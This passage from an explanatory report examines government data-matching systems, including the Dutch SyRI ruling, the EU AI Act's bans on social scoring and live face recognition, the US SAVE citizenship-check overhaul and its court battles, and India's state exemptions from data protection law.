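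Civil rights organisations sued, and a trade union joined them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. But they found that nobody outside the government could check the risk model, and that the state had no duty to tell people that it had analysed their data or written a report on them. The state said SyRI did not use deep learning, a form of AI, but the court could not verify this. The judges also saw a risk of discrimination, because the system might connect fraud with poverty or an immigrant background without anyone noticing.

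The state argued that a risk report only starts an investigation and doesn't take away anyone's benefits. The judges replied that such a report still has a significant effect on a person's private life. The same reasoning would apply to much of the software that flags people for officials to check.

The government didn't appeal, and SyRI ended. However, the court had objected to how the law was written, not to joining records as such. In 2024 the Dutch senate approved a law that lets public bodies, and in some cases private ones, share and analyse data in partnerships against organised crime and fraud. Opponents had nicknamed it "Super SyRI". It includes more safeguards than the SyRI legislation but allows partnerships to pool large amounts of data.

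### What the EU's AI Act bans

The EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, whether or not the data was lawfully collected. It prohibits social scoring, in which a system rates people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one where the data came from, or to treatment out of proportion to what the person did. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a welfare agency that predicts fraud from irrelevant facts, such as a spouse's nationality.

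The unrelated-setting rule works much like purpose limitation. A city could not refuse someone a nursery place because of a low AI score based on her parking fines and library record. But it could use AI to compare benefit claims with wage records, because income is relevant to benefits. Haryana's system estimates a family's income partly from its electricity use. A system like this would probably be lawful under the ban if its estimates were fair, but Haryana's were often unfair.

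The Act also bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions:

- searching for particular victims of crimes such as kidnapping and trafficking, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A country has to pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use, although in an emergency police can start without approval and apply for it within 24 hours.

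These bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but they leave large gaps. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for national security. Police can also record a crowd and search the footage for faces later, under looser rules in the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that chapter, in most cases until as late as December 2027. Member states may decide whether their public bodies can be fined.

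Hungary's 2025 face-search law was an early test of the ban on live facial recognition. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union argued that the law's searches of still images were fast enough to break the ban, but the law was still in force after the government that passed it left office.

### How SAVE became a search of the whole population

In 1986 the US Congress created SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements) so benefits offices could check the immigration status of foreign applicants. An official entered one person's immigration number and received an answer based on immigration records. Most people born in the United States have no such number, so officials usually couldn't look them up in SAVE.

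On 25 March 2025, President Trump ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to give states a way to check voters' citizenship. In May, DHS and the Social Security Administration, which had listed living immigrants as dead weeks earlier, agreed to connect SAVE, the DHS system for checking immigration status, to the Social Security master file. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan (2026) describes three changes to SAVE in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*: it now covered people born in the United States, officials could search it by Social Security number, and they could upload a list of people to check at once.

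A state checks its voters by sending SAVE a spreadsheet of their names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. SAVE passes these to the Social Security Administration, which reports whether each detail matches its records, whether the person is a citizen and whether she has died. If the records suggest that she isn't a citizen and include an immigration number, SAVE searches other federal databases and an official reviews the result. If SAVE can't confirm that she is a citizen, the state has to ask her for proof. None of this requires AI, because the files can be linked by a number they already share.

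DHS also gains data from each search. According to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's order in the same case, *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026), DHS keeps a file for ten years on each person looked up. When a state enters only the last four digits of a Social Security number, DHS receives all nine.

### The citizens whom SAVE flagged

The Social Security Administration records whether people are citizens when they apply for a Social Security number. Immigrants who later become citizens don't have to tell the agency, since the change often doesn't affect their benefits. Its file may still list them as foreigners, so one voter in Virginia, known in the case as J. Doe 6, tried to correct the record before the November 2025 elections but failed.

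In internal reviews from July and September 2025, which Sooknanan quotes, DHS staff wrote that inaccurate Social Security data "could cause incomplete or false results". They also recorded that the new system did not comply with the Privacy Act.

According to government figures in NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), SAVE checked over 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as possible noncitizens, or about one in 2,300. Texas ran all 18 million of its voters through the system, which flagged 2,724.

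Nearly everyone passed, but these figures don't show whether the flags were right. Very few noncitizens register to vote, so even a small number of citizens with outdated records can make up a large share of the people flagged, just as innocent people outnumbered organisers in the earlier example. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a quarter of the flagged voters in Travis County, Texas, had already proved their citizenship. The same share nationally would be about 7,200 people, though one county is a poor guide to 26 states. Some of the county's other flagged voters may also have been citizens. The government has not published an error rate.

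Some Texans lost their voter registration after they were wrongly flagged and didn't reply to letters from election officials. *Lawsuit challenges Trump administration’s illegal national citizenship database*, a page by CREW, one of the groups representing the plaintiffs, says one such voter could not vote in the 2026 Texas primary.

### Four rulings in ten months

The League of Women Voters, some of its state branches and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued in September 2025. On 17 November, Judge Sooknanan refused to suspend the new system while the case went on. The Washington Times (2025) reported that she "doubts the lawfulness" of the programme but found that the plaintiffs had not yet shown it was causing irreparable harm.

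By then the agencies had published the notices that the Privacy Act requires. DHS published its notice on 31 October, more than five months after the system opened, and said the changes took effect immediately, before anyone could comment. Both agencies also added "routine uses" that allowed the exchange of data. The American form of purpose limitation has a serious weakness, because an agency that wants to use data in a new way can write the new purpose itself, and only a court can then decide whether that purpose is compatible with the old one.

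On 22 June 2026 Sooknanan set aside the overhaul and both notices. She found that the agencies had broken the confidentiality rule in the Social Security Act, shared personal records without consent in breach of the Privacy Act, and failed to consult the public in time. She also found their decision arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. She noted that Congress passed the Privacy Act after a public outcry over 1960s plans for a single federal data centre. When Congress regulated data matching in 1988, it added that nothing in the new law authorised a national data bank.

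DHS general counsel James Percival accused the left of fighting to stop the government from solving problems that the left insists don't exist, according to Euronews (2026). The government made a more substantial legal case in its *Emergency motion for an immediate administrative stay and stay pending appeal* (2026), arguing that any harm to voters came from the independent decisions of state officials, and that no law stops the federal government from telling states whether it can verify a voter's citizenship. States do have to keep accurate voter rolls, and a 1996 immigration law requires DHS to answer when they ask about someone's status.

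A federal court in Florida soon issued an order that conflicted with the ruling. On 7 July it told DHS to restore several states' access to the new searches, which DHS had promised them in a settlement. The court was enforcing that settlement and did not decide whether the system was legal.

On 4 September the D.C. Circuit refused, by two votes to one, to suspend Sooknanan's decision during the appeal. Much of its reasoning was procedural, because the government had raised its main arguments on the Social Security Act only after losing, but the court also doubted the arguments themselves. The government said it disclosed only whether a person was a citizen, but the court thought that confirming a Social Security number might itself be a disclosure. UIDAI similarly says that its yes-or-no answers reveal very little. The court added that the 1996 law expressly allows Social Security matching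 for checks on new employees but doesn't mention it in the section on questions from states.

The Supreme Court reversed the position on 25 September, by six votes to three, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). The majority agreed that the plaintiffs could probably sue, because Social Security still listed one League member in Louisiana, a citizen, as a foreigner. But it thought they would probably lose, because the 1996 law says that "notwithstanding" any other law, no official or agency may restrict the exchange of citizenship information with DHS. The majority concluded that this probably overrides the Privacy Act and the Social Security Act. It also found that blocking the system would harm the government by denying it what the government considers the best tool for answering states.

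In her dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson argued that the 1996 law stops officials from blocking an exchange but doesn't cancel other laws that forbid it. The majority called this distinction "illusory". According to NPR, she also objected that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalised citizens who might lose their registration.

The Court decided only whether the system could run during the appeal, so its reading of the law isn't final. If that reading stands, the Privacy Act will do little to limit the flow of citizenship data to DHS. The reading wouldn't clearly apply to tax or medical records, which the 1996 law doesn't mention. The plaintiffs also accused DHS of pooling such records in a "data lake", but Sooknanan's order set aside only the changes to SAVE and the two notices.

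The stay lasts until the appeal is over and the Supreme Court has dealt with any further request to hear the case, according to the Court's docket. EPIC's *League of Women Voters v. DHS (Modified SAVE System)* still listed the appeal as pending in mid-November 2026. Federal law bars states from removing voters in bulk during the 90 days before a federal election, which limited what they could do with SAVE until the midterms on 3 November.

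In March 2026 Trump also ordered agencies to use SAVE and other records to make a list of adult citizens in each state. Together, these lists would come close to a national register, built from information that Americans gave the government for other reasons. The order faces a separate legal challenge.

### India's exemptions for the state

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 places duties on companies but makes it fairly easy for the state to reuse data. If someone has agreed to let the state process their data for one benefit, section 7 also allows it to use that data for other benefits, services, certificates and licences. The state can also use data from any official register that the central government has named for this purpose, without asking the person. The 2025 rules under the Act require officials to use only the data they need, but the law still permits much of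 the joining of records that a strict rule limiting data to its original purpose would prevent.

Section 17 goes further by letting the central government exempt any state body from the whole Act on grounds such as security or public order. Even without such an order, most of the Act's duties don't apply when someone processes data to prevent, detect or investigate a crime. The Act therefore adds little protection for students whose faces Delhi's police searched at a protest. The state also doesn't have to delete data once it has finished using it, though companies generally do.

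The government can reasonably argue that welfare offices shouldn't have to ask a poor family for the same consent repeatedly, and that the police can't ask a suspect for permission. Neither argument justifies letting the central government exempt its own agencies from every duty in the Act, including the duty to keep data secure. The central government also appoints the members of the board that enforces the Act. The rules gave organisations until May 2027 to comply with most of the Act.

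Indians can still rely on their constitutional right to privacy. But the Supreme Court upheld most of Aadhaar in 2018 partly because it believed that different agencies would keep their information separate, and the 2023 Act contains no general rule requiring them to do so.

### Who can sue, and how soon

Courts blocked all four of the systems below, but at different stages and with different results.

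| System | Who sued | Before the main ruling | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German census, 1983 | Residents | The court stopped it before it began | A revised census took place in 1987 |
| Dutch SyRI, 2020 | Civil rights groups and a union | Several cities had used it | SyRI is gone, but a newer law allows other data partnerships |
| Hesse's police software, 2023 | Residents, organised by a civil rights group | Police had used it for more than five years | Still in use under a narrower law |
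| American SAVE overhaul, 2026 | Voter and privacy groups | It had operated for 13 months | In use while the appeal continues |

The people most affected by secret analysis often don't know that it has happened. German residents can challenge a surveillance law by showing that it is likely to affect them, without proving that the police searched their data. Dutch law lets organisations sue in the public interest. American plaintiffs must show a concrete injury to a particular person. The SAVE plaintiffs could do this because some of their members knew that Social Security listed them as foreigners. Someone whose records were joined correctly, and who objected only to the joining, would find it harder to show such an injury.

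The need to show harm also slows the courts down. The German judges in 1983 acted before anyone had filled in a form. In November 2025, however, Sooknanan couldn't suspend a system she thought was probably illegal, because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm. By June 2026 they had evidence of cancelled registrations, but states had already sent in tens of millions of voters' records.

Protection also depends on how easily lawmakers can override the rule. Germany's right to informational self-determination comes from the constitution, so parliaments must follow it when they write new police laws. The Dutch court relied on a European treaty that takes priority over national law. The Privacy Act is an ordinary statute, and six justices thought a single phrase in a later statute had probably overridden part of it.

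A ruling against joining records can't fully undo a search that has already happened. If the appeals court upholds Sooknanan's ruling, the government will have to disconnect SAVE from the Social Security file again. But states will still have their lists of flagged voters, and someone whose registration a state wrongly cancelled will still have missed an election. A stronger order would require DHS to delete the files it keeps for ten years and every state that received a result to recheck the people it removed.
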